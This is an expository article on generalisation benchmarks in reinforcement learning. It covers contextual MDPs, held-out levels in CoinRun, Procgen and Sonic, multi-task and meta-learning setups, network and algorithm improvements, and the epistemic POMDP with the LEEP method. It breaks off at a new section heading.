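# Generalisation benchmarks in reinforcement learning: context variation, multi-task learning and meta-learning

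## Contexts, tasks and held-out tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot and receives a numerical reward that is higher when it does well. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The method has produced strong players of Go, chess and Atari games, and controllers for real robots.

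For a long time, researchers trained and scored an agent in the same environment. A good score showed that the agent could master that environment, but not whether it could do anything else. Generalisation benchmarks are standard sets of environments, with rules for training and testing, that test agents more broadly. Some test an agent in versions of an environment that it has never encountered. Some train a single agent on many tasks, and others measure how quickly an experienced agent learns a new one. These three lines of work developed somewhat separately and use the same words in different senses, so a common notation is useful.

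### A maze as a decision process

The maze game in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) is simple enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent moves around a grid of objects, some with positive reward and others with negative reward. Running out of time loses 1 point, and the best possible total is 2.1 in every maze. An episode is one game from start to finish. The state is everything at a given moment that affects what can happen next: the walls, the remaining objects and the agent's cell. An action is a move. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, though many researchers multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 so that they count for less.

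A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$, and in current systems a neural network computes these probabilities. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

The standard mathematical model of such a game is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution $p(s_0)$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. If the agent sees only part of the state, for example through a camera that doesn't show what is behind it, the model is a partially observable MDP, and the history may be useful.

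### Memorised environments

In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues pointed out in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that a score on a single environment can prove little. Their example was Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The best policy is so well known that anyone could write it into an algorithm by hand and beat every competitor that actually learns. A milder version of this can happen without cheating, because designers tune their methods on a simulator that supplies unlimited data, and their knowledge of the environment ends up in the algorithm. Whiteson and colleagues proposed sampling the test environments from a distribution, as in a helicopter-hovering contest where every trial had a different and unknown wind.

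Zhang and colleagues showed that a trained network can memorise its training levels. In their maze game, each level's id is a random seed that determines the starting layout, so they could train on one set of levels and test on another. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels at three degrees of difficulty. Training reward reached the optimum in every case, but test reward varied widely, rising with the number of training levels. Agents trained on only ten levels did badly in every type of maze.

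A second experiment leaves less room for other explanations. The researchers randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward, using the level id to keep the flips the same each time a level was played. At a flip probability of one half, there is no rule to learn, so agents cannot perform well on new levels. Agents trained on small sets of levels still came close to the maximum training reward, and even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes, they did far better in training than an untrained agent would.

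Atari researchers had long known that deterministic games encourage memorisation. Brute, a search method that replays fixed sequences of actions without looking at the screen, had outperformed the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers usually responded by adding randomness, such as by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action or varying the starting position. Zhang and colleagues tried these measures on the mazes, but agents could still overfit. Adding randomness to the training levels at evaluation time did not reliably expose the agents that had memorised them, but testing on separate levels did.

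### Contexts

Researchers use the contextual Markov decision process to define "separate levels" precisely. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced it with the example of a website. The context is the set of influences that stay fixed during a visit, such as the visitor's age, location and device, and that affect how the visitor responds to pages and advertisements. The paper defines a function that maps each context $c$ to an ordinary MDP. The states and actions are the same in every context, but the transitions, rewards and starting states may differ. The site may know the context or may have to infer it from the visitor's behaviour, and the paper addresses the second case.

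*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly different form of the idea, taken from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021), in which the context is part of the state. A full state is a pair $(s', c)$, where $s'$ can change at each step while $c$ stays fixed throughout an episode. At the start of an episode, the environment draws $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$ and then a starting state from $p(s'|c)$. An observation function $\phi(s', c)$ determines what the agent sees, which may or may not include the context.

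Hallak and colleagues argued against folding the context into the state because doing so produces one large model made of disconnected pieces. This is a fair objection when estimating transition probabilities, but the combined form is more convenient for designing tests because it gives a single process, and a single policy to score, across all contexts.

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a simple gridworld in which the agent has to reach a goal in a building with four rooms. The context consists of the agent's starting cell and direction, the position of the goal and the positions of the doorways. The agent trains on 40 contexts and is then tested on 40 new ones.

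A level is one concrete version of a game, produced from one context. A task is a decision problem with its own objective, such as opening a drawer, and the same task can come in many contexts, such as different drawer positions. Not all papers use "task" this way. Weltevrede and colleagues call each context a task, and in much work on meta-learning any MDP counts as a task, even if it differs from another only in the goal's location.

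A context can change the starting state, the dynamics, the observation or the reward. All four can vary for a self-driving car, one of the examples in the survey by Kirk and colleagues. The journey can begin in different places (starting state), the road surface affects how the car responds to steering and braking (dynamics), weather and daylight alter what it observes (observation), and the destination sets the reward. Benchmarks have not covered the four evenly. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 varied the starting state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and none varied only the reward. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to engineering effort, because rearranging or repainting objects is easy, a variable physics engine takes more work, and a variable reward also requires a way to tell the agent what it is supposed to do.

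With contexts in place, the score of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return averaged over them:

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole contextual process, $\mathcal{M}_c$ is the single MDP that results from context $c$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected return in that MDP. The designer of a test picks a training set $C_{train}$ and a test set $C_{test}$ from all possible contexts. Write $\mathcal{M}|_{C}$ for the process restricted to the contexts in $C$, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Let $R_{train}(\pi)$ be the policy's expected return in $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{train}}$ and $R_{test}(\pi)$ its expected return in $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{test}}$. The generalisation gap is the difference:

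$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R_{train}(\pi) - R_{test}(\pi)$$

An agent that averaged a return of 2.1 on its training mazes and 0.6 on unseen ones would have a gap of 1.5. The gap needs to be reported with the test return, since a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

Benchmarks differ on whether the training and test contexts may overlap. In the four-room experiment, the test contexts are held out, so the agent never trains on them. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games, agents train on 200 seeds and are tested on seeds drawn from the full set, including those 200. This overlap makes a negligible difference when the supply of seeds is very large.

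### Three settings in one notation

The three families of benchmark differ in what they hold out, in what the agent knows about its task and in which episodes count.

| Setting | Held out | What the agent knows about its task | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generalisation | Contexts | Whatever the observation shows; the context may be visible or hidden | Return in the test contexts, with no further training there |
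| Multi-task reinforcement learning | No tasks | A label that identifies the task | Average return or success rate on the training tasks |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | Tasks, or new goals within one task | Usually no label; the agent learns from the rewards it collects | Return or success rate after a set number of adaptation episodes |

Kirk and colleagues call the problem in the first row zero-shot policy transfer. The learner may interact with $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{train}}$ for a fixed number of steps or episodes, and must then produce a policy that maximises expected return in the test contexts, $R_{test}(\pi)$. They argue that this problem matters in practice because agents need so much experience, and make so many mistakes while learning, that they often cannot learn safely where people want to use them. The policy may still depend on everything that has happened so far in the current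 episode, so a walking robot can use its first few steps to judge how slippery the floor is and adjust, but it cannot carry that knowledge into a second attempt.

Showing an agent its context does not always help. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) compared agents that could observe a physical quantity, such as the length of a pendulum, with agents that could not. On the pendulum, the informed agents collected more reward during training. On a four-legged robot whose torso mass varied, they did much worse, with an area under the reward curve of −20,673 against 57,552 for the uninformed agents. These figures are for the training contexts, so they reflect how well the agents learned to use the information, not how well they transferred to new contexts.

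For the second row, *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, gives the usual formulation. The policy is $\pi(a|s,z)$, where $z$ encodes the identity of the task, often as a list of zeros with a one in that task's position. The objective is average return over the tasks, and there is no separate test set, so the tasks in $C_{test}$ are the tasks in $C_{train}$. A high score therefore means that one network can hold many skills at once, but it does not measure how well the network copes with a new task. A bare label would be little help with a new task, because nothing in training gives meaning to a position in the list that was always zero.

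Meta-reinforcement learning removes the label and adds time. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop $f_\theta$ is a learning procedure that takes the agent's experience of a task so far and produces a policy for it. The outer loop adjusts the parameters $\theta$, over many training tasks, so that the inner loop learns faster. The agent spends a trial of $H$ episodes in one task, and the first $K$ of them, the adaptation episodes, are free. The objective is

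$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_{K+1} + G_{K+2} + \dots + G_{H}\right]$$

where $G_k$ is the return of the $k$-th episode in the trial. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over tasks drawn at random from the task distribution and over the episodes that unfold while the inner loop $f_\theta$ learns each one. The choice of $K$ matters for behaviour. If $K$ is zero, every blunder costs reward from the first step. With a few free episodes, the agent can afford to try something risky just to find out what it does.

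Beck and colleagues note that the meta-learning problem is also a contextual MDP, in which the agent cannot see the context and has to infer it from the rewards and transitions it experiences. They call multi-task learning an easier version of the problem because the agent is given a label for the context and does not have to infer it.

How much the agent has to infer depends on conventions that a headline score does not show. *METTA* (2026), which evaluates a meta-learning method on Meta-World, follows the current conventions. In the single-task test, the agent cannot see the goal's coordinates and has to find the goal by trial and error. In the larger tests, with 10 or 45 training tasks, the observation includes the coordinates, so the agent mostly has to work out which type of task it is in. The score itself can also mislead. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, uses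 the mean success rate for both multi-task learning and meta-learning, but averages it over training tasks for multi-task learning and over five unseen tasks for meta-learning.

### One policy for all contexts

Some collections of contexts make a poor test no matter how good the agent is. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes ruling these out by requiring that a single policy be optimal in every training and test context. Supervised learning meets this condition automatically. Each picture has one correct label, so some function labels every picture correctly, and the practical problem is to find it. In reinforcement learning, however, two contexts can look identical but require opposite actions.

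Their main example is hidden physics. In many simulated-robot tasks, the agent observes the positions and velocities of its joints. A single snapshot of these does not show the strength of gravity, but the best movement depends on it, so a policy that acts on the snapshot alone cannot be optimal under both weak and strong gravity. The policy with the highest average return is a compromise between contexts, though it may be enough for a designer who mainly wants robustness.

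Irpan and Song propose giving the policy all the information it needs to predict the best action. The designer can append the gravity value to the observation, or supply the recent history so that the policy can infer the value. Some Atari agents already use history in a limited way, receiving the last four frames of the game so that they can detect which way objects are moving.

The same problem is starker when the reward varies. Suppose a maze contains a key and a bell, and the episode ends when the agent touches either one. In half of the contexts the key is worth +1 and the bell −1. In the other half the values are swapped, but the screen looks the same. An agent that goes for the key with probability $q$ has an expected return of $2q - 1$ in the contexts where the key is good and $1 - 2q$ where the bell is good. The average is zero whatever $q$ is, so the test cannot distinguish the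 best possible agent from one that chooses at random.

Any signal of the current goal lets a single policy choose the right object. If the border of the maze is red when the key is rewarded and blue when the bell is, one policy can earn +1 every time. A task label can provide the same information in multi-task learning. In meta-learning, the reward itself can be the signal. The agent touches the key in a first episode that isn't scored, sees what reward it gets, and chooses correctly in the second. This is why Kirk and colleagues say that a benchmark with varying rewards often has to give the policy some indication of the goal, which accounts for the extra design work they mention.

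Even when a good policy exists, training may not find it, and the agent may do better to aim for a different one. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has not visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or use a hand-drawn map, which is always right if read correctly. Map-reading is therefore the optimal policy in every zoo. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read the maps perfectly and has no reason to look through windows. But if its map-reading succeeds in only 80% of new zoos, it would find the otters more often there by looking through the windows.

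Ghosh and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment. An agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give its single best answer, and on new pictures it kept repeating that answer even when it was wrong. A variant that moved on to its next-best guess performed equally well in training and better on the test pictures. The standard algorithm repeats wrong guesses because it treats the problem as fully known. But a few training contexts leave the agent uncertain about all the others, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that a policy meant for new contexts should allow for that uncertainty. Unchanged optimality is best read as a minimum requirement on the benchmark.

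All the agents so far have had a reward to learn from, even those in zero-shot tests, which receive it throughout training. Their goals are specified by a reward function that gives the learner feedback, whereas a demonstrated goal reaches the learner only through examples of someone pursuing it. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests learning from demonstrated goals in a small two-dimensional world. The learner sees demonstrations in one arrangement of objects and has to achieve the same thing in others, without any reward. The evaluators use a scoring function that the learner cannot query. If the demonstrator pushes a red square into a corner, the learner has to decide whether a yellow circle should go there too. More demonstrations with the same red square would not resolve this, though a few attempts with feedback from a reward function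 would.

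## Game levels generated from random seeds

To test an agent in unseen contexts, researchers need many contexts. Most commonly, they keep a game's rules and reward fixed and build its levels with a program called a level generator. The generator uses random numbers, which a computer derives entirely from a starting value called the seed. A given seed therefore always produces the same level, and changing the seed almost always produces a new one.

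In CoinRun, a platform game OpenAI built for this purpose, the generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3. It then chooses how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. Many maze games use Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a grid of closed cells and removes walls in random order until a path joins every pair of cells. It skips any wall whose two sides are already connected.

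The seed serves as the context $c$. A researcher picks a fixed list of training seeds, for example 0 to 199, and each training episode uses a level generated from a seed drawn at random from that list. After training, the researcher freezes the policy and scores it on levels from other seeds. The agent sees the screen but never the seed. The researcher can set exactly how many levels the agent trains on, but can't control which features of a level change.

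### Sonic

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), one of the first benchmarks to separate training levels from test levels, used existing game levels rather than generated ones. It took 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and held out 11 for testing. The games are divided into zones, each with its own scenery and objects. Every test level came from a zone that also had levels in the training set, so the agent faced new layouts made of mostly familiar parts. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed.

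The Sonic benchmark let an agent keep learning for a million steps on each test level, about 18 hours of game time, so it did not measure zero-shot generalisation. The agent's score was the average over all episodes in that period, which meant that fast learners did better than slow ones that ended up equally good. The benchmark resembles meta-reinforcement learning, except that early attempts count towards the score.

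Nichol and colleagues tested two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps, while Rainbow estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. When trained from scratch on each test level, PPO scored 1,489 and Rainbow 2,749. A script that replayed its highest-scoring button sequences, without using the screen image, beat PPO with 1,904. Training first on the 47 other levels more than doubled PPO's score to 3,128 but raised Rainbow's only to 2,969. Four people who practised on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for one hour, averaged 7,438.

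Training on other levels clearly helped PPO, but the best result with it was only slightly above the best result without it. After about 50 million steps of joint training, scores on the training levels kept improving but scores on the test levels did not. The researchers had 47 levels available, so they couldn't test whether a few thousand would have solved the problem.

### CoinRun and the number of levels

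*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to answer that question. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Later researchers exploited this regularity by moving the coin. An episode ends when the agent touches an obstacle or a monster, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward, so the score amounts to the percentage of levels the agent completes.

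The researchers trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, in which it encountered about two million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps with PPO and received no further training on the test levels. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They also compared two convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it: Nature-CNN, which has three convolutional layers and comes from early work on Atari games, and IMPALA-CNN, which has 15.

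| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
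| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, both agents completed nearly every training level but failed on a third of the new ones. The larger network outperformed the small one only when there were more training levels. With 2,000, it did as well on new levels as the small network did with an unlimited supply. The small network's success on its training levels fell as the set grew, presumably because it could memorise a hundred levels but not thousands, and its general skill at the game was weaker.

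Agents needed even more training levels in two harder games. In a version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over the platforms, an agent trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, and the gap became small only at about 6,400 levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only the 9 × 9 cells around it, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 mazes the gap was still almost 12 percentage points, and it disappeared at around 128,000.

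In the many-coin game, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The rise would be odd in supervised learning, where more training data is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that easy levels teach skills the agent needs for hard ones, so a large and varied set works as a curriculum.

They then fixed the training set at 500 CoinRun levels and tried several kinds of regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both narrowed the gap, though dropout narrowed it less. Covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours also helped, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining the coloured rectangles,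 batch normalisation and L2 worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, which suggests that they address much the same weakness.

Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. The researchers added it in two ways, by sometimes replacing the chosen action with a random one and by giving the policy a bonus for spreading probability more evenly across actions. In the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, added randomness had not reliably prevented overfitting. The CoinRun result is consistent with this because the agents improved but still performed worse on new levels than on training levels.

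### Procgen

A single game can have quirks, so much of the same OpenAI team later built a suite of 16, with CoinRun as the first. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite as Procgen Benchmark. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the agent collects coloured keys to open the locks that guard a gem, and in BigFish it eats smaller fish until it is the biggest. Others are shooting games, platform games and variations on arcade classics such as Frogger and Ms. Pac-Man. All 16 use the same 15 actions and show the agent a 64 × 64 pixel colour image, so one program can train an agent on any of them.

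The generator sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. It can also set part of the goal. In Plunder, the agent has to sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones, and the enemy's colour changes from level to level. A picture in the corner of the screen shows the current colour, so a single policy can still pick the right targets in every level. Once the seed is fixed, nothing in a level is random apart from the agent's own choices, so an agent could in principle memorise the entire course of a training level.

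Procgen has two standard protocols for generalisation. In easy mode, the agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps. In hard mode, it trains on 500 more difficult levels for 200 million steps. Both protocols test the agent on the full range of levels. Procgen's developers estimate that training on each game takes about 3 hours on a graphics processor in easy mode and 24 in hard mode. Most later work uses easy mode.

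Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game in hard mode to see how many levels an agent needs to generalise. Agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, including the many-coin version of CoinRun, training scores rose as the set grew beyond a certain size. They chose 500 levels as the standard, near the point where generalisation begins, to leave room for better methods to show an improvement.

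Another experiment imitated the way researchers had long trained agents on Atari games. The agent always began on the same first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and returned to the first when it failed. It rarely got past the twentieth level. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels, even though in most games they had become competent at the early levels and seemed to be making real progress.

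Larger networks again did better. Doubling and quadrupling the number of filters in each layer of IMPALA-CNN, which multiplies the number of weights by roughly four and sixteen, improved both learning speed and test scores. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn.

Designers may tune their methods to a public benchmark, a danger that Whiteson and colleagues had described. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 whose organisers guarded against this by creating four extra games for evaluating the entries. This kept entire games hidden from the algorithms' designers, whereas seeds hold out only levels of a known game.

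### Methods that raised the scores

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) examined the code of twelve Procgen projects and argues for reporting the score of random play beside every generalisation gap. The projects include a good sample of the early approaches, several of which alter the game images. RAD (2020) changes the screens during training, for example by cropping or recolouring them, so that the agent cannot rely on exact pixels. UCB-DrAC automatically chooses a suitable change for each game, and mixreg trains on blends of two screens.

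Other projects changed which levels the agent trains on or how its network learns. PLR returns more often to the training levels where the agent's predictions are furthest off, because the agent probably has the most left to learn from them. DAAC uses separate networks for the policy and the value (the estimate of future reward). The value of a position can depend on details of a particular level, such as its length, and a shared network that learns to recognise those details may start to base its actions on them. EDE, from 2023, encourages the agent to explore actions whose results it is unsure about.

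Since 2024, some of the clearest gains have come from redesigning the network. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave the network several recent frames at once, used filters that extend across time as well as space, and added more filters to each layer. Together with recent advances in learning algorithms, these changes reduced the average gap to a perfect score from 0.58 to 0.36. The original Procgen experiments found that extra frames made little difference on their own, so the other changes probably account for most of the gain.

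A programming mistake led to another improvement. While experimenting with removing weights from IMPALA-CNN, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) accidentally removed almost all of them from a single layer, and the agent still played well. That layer receives the output of every filter at every position in the image, and it holds 84% of the standard network's weights. *Impoola* averages each filter's output over the whole image before passing it to this layer. At twice the standard width, this reduces the network from 1.44 million weights to 0.41 million.

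Their largest network scored 17% higher on test levels than the largest version of IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer weights. Averaging discards most of the information about where on the screen something is. The gains were greatest in games where the view does not follow the agent, so the same situation can occur anywhere on the screen. A network that responds to a situation in the same way wherever it occurs needs to learn less from each level.

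Some of the same researchers tested larger images in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026), rendering the games at up to 112 × 112 pixels without showing more of the level. They followed the easy protocol, with 200 levels and 25 million steps, and normalised the scores so that 1 is close to the best possible result in each game. They summarised the scores with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. On test levels, the averaging network, at four times the standard width, scored 0.674 with large images. IMPALA-CNN's best score was 0.527, at 80 × 80 pixels.

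This score is high by recent standards, but part of it comes from using higher-resolution images. With standard images and twice the standard width, the averaging network scored about 0.57. Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot, which suggests that low resolution caused part of what looked like poor generalisation. Training at the highest resolution took about 2.7 times as long.

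Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, instead improved the learning algorithm, working on methods that, like Rainbow, estimate the value of each action. In these methods, a reward can raise the estimate for an action, and the higher estimate then feeds into the next update, so the value keeps rising. The researchers broke this loop, trained several networks together to reduce errors, and reset layers whose weights had become extreme. Under the easy protocol, their interquartile mean was 0.39, compared with 0.27 for PPO. BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot improved most, while Maze and Heist, where rewards are rare, remained difficult.

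The two teams used different baselines, so these figures don't show that the network with larger images is almost twice as good as the new algorithm. Chen and colleagues compared their method with the PPO results from the original Procgen work, at 0.27, while Trumpp and colleagues got 0.527 from PPO with a wider IMPALA-CNN and slightly larger images. The two baselines differ by more than either team's improvement over its own baseline.

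Scores can differ noticeably even between implementations of the same method. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes new implementations of two earlier algorithms, PPG and DCPG. The new PPG scored about 10% higher on test levels than the original, while the new DCPG scored lower than its published result. Hard mode is even less standardised, because both studies of averaging networks trained for 100 million steps, half the original amount. Comparisons within one study are therefore the most reliable evidence.

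### Why a few levels are not enough

In the experiments with larger images, agents scored about 0.9 on their 200 training levels, and even the best network had a gap of 0.23. One explanation is that the networks learn the wrong visual features. Ghosh and colleagues argue that there is a further problem that better features alone cannot fully solve. Their robot zookeeper and clothing picture examples showed that the best policy for the training contexts can be a poor one for new contexts, and they also explain why mathematically.

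Suppose an agent has learned everything there is to know about its training levels. Call this evidence $\mathcal{D}$. Many different games are consistent with $\mathcal{D}$, because they agree on all the training levels and differ only on others. Let $P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})$ be the probability, given the evidence, that the true game, with all its levels, is $\mathcal{M}$. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ at test time is then

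$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return if the true game is $\mathcal{M}$. This formula also describes a partially observable process. At the start of each episode, chance selects a game $\mathcal{M}$ and keeps it fixed, and the agent sees the screen but not which game it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge. The screen may show everything relevant, but the agent does not know how to read all of it.

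For example, an agent in a small maze stands at a junction between a left and a right corridor, one of which leads to the exit. A pattern on the wall always indicates the correct corridor. If the agent takes the wrong one, it loses 1 point and returns to the junction. The episode ends when it reaches the exit or has made 20 wrong turns. The agent has learned to read every pattern in its training levels, but this pattern is new. Given the evidence from training, the left corridor is 80% likely to be correct and the right 20%.

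A policy that always takes the likelier corridor loses nothing in 80% of such levels. In the other 20%, it walks into the same dead end 20 times, so its average return is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-20) = -4$. A policy that tries left first and switches to right if left was wrong averages $-0.2$. This policy has to remember what has happened in the episode, whereas a player who could read the pattern would need no memory.

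If the agent has no memory, it should choose at random, with the right odds. Let $q$ be the probability of going left. When the exit is on the left, the agent makes $(1-q)/q$ wrong turns on average, and when it is on the right, $q/(1-q)$. Ignoring the limit of 20, which makes little difference here, the expected number of wrong turns is

$$0.8\,\frac{1-q}{q} + 0.2\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This is smallest at $q = 2/3$, where it equals 0.8. Going left 80% of the time, to match the agent's beliefs, gives 1.0, the same as tossing a coin. Ghosh and colleagues show that in their picture-guessing game, the best policy without memory chooses each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being correct. Here the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives $q = 2/3$.

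As with the zookeeper's maps, ordinary training gives the agent no reason to learn either strategy, because it has already learned the answer for every training level. This may partly explain why networks with and without memory did about equally well in the original Procgen experiments, though the designers had also chosen games that need little memory.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy can be optimal in nearly every game that fits the agent's evidence and still do worse on average than acting at random. In an example that follows their proof, an agent can either stay, for a reward of 0, or switch. Switching earns 1 point per step in 99% of the games that fit its evidence and loses 199 in the remaining 1%. Always switching is therefore optimal in 99% of the possible games, but it loses an average of 1 point per step across all of them, while choosing at random loses half a point.

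In another construction, the best policy takes an action that is suboptimal in every possible game. There are two equally likely games, and the agent can either stay, which always earns 0, or switch in one of two ways. Each way of switching earns 1 point in a different game and loses 2 in the other, for an average of −0.5. An agent that knew which game it was in would therefore switch, but an agent without memory that does not know should stay.

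Random actions are a crude way to hedge, which may partly explain why they helped in CoinRun. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same kind of randomness everywhere can fail badly. An agent in a maze should act decisively where it recognises the situation and explore where it does not, so the amount of randomness has to depend on how unsure it is.

Their algorithm, LEEP, approximates this with four policies. Each one trains with PPO on its own random sample of the training levels, so a level that one policy has trained on may be new to another. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these values to sum to one. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the highest values are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, and the combined policy goes left 53% of the time. When the policies all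 strongly favour the same action, the combined policy does too. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combined one.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with large gaps between training and test scores, using 200 training levels. On new levels, it scored higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish, with a smaller gap in all four. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below the untrained agent's, while LEEP avoided this decline. Training several policies without the penalty gave part of the benefit. Averaging the policies' probabilities worked less well than taking the highest. Distral, a multi-task method with a similar structure, sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve test scores as LEEP did.

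Imitation learning provides similar evidence. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) trained agents to copy demonstrations from 200 levels of Maze and Heist. Some demonstrators had a normal view, while others had part of the information hidden and had to search. Both groups of agents did about equally well on the training levels. On new levels, agents that copied the blindfolded demonstrators kept improving with training, while the other agents' scores fell slightly. Searching is useful to an agent that cannot yet interpret a new maze, but an expert who sees the whole route never demonstrates how to search.

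The improvements from better networks show that uncertainty depends partly on the network. Trumpp and colleagues narrowed the gap with ordinary PPO and no deliberate hedging. In terms of the epistemic POMDP, a network that tends to learn the right rule from 200 levels leaves less uncertainty to hedge against. Hedging and better networks should therefore be compatible, but LEEP's results come from four games and the network results from PPO agents, so neither set of experiments measures how much hedging would add to the best current networks.

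## Environments whose variation is controlled factor by factor

Changing the random seed changes many things at once. A new level of a Procgen game may have a longer course, different enemies and a darker background, and if an agent fails there, researchers can't tell from its score which of these caused the failure. Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that rely on seeds alone because the researcher cannot choose which property changes between training and testing. Seeds have no useful order, so level 12 is no more like level 13 than like level 9,000. To test an agent on longer levels, someone would have to label the generated levels or modify the generator to expose its settings.

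Researchers can also build the context from factors, which are named quantities they set directly, such as a friction coefficient, the number of obstacles or a colour scheme. In the survey Kirk and colleagues released in 2021, 21 of the 55 environments used seeds, some of them alongside such factors. Most of the 55 varied more than one part of the decision process, which makes it harder to trace a failure to its cause. Ten varied only the observation, nine only the starting state and one only the dynamics.

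Kirk and colleagues recommend combining seeded generation with direct control of individual factors. In MiniHack, a set of dungeon games, the researcher can describe the important parts of a dungeon and let a generator fill in the rest. This keeps the variety that seeds provide while letting the researcher control the factor under study.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

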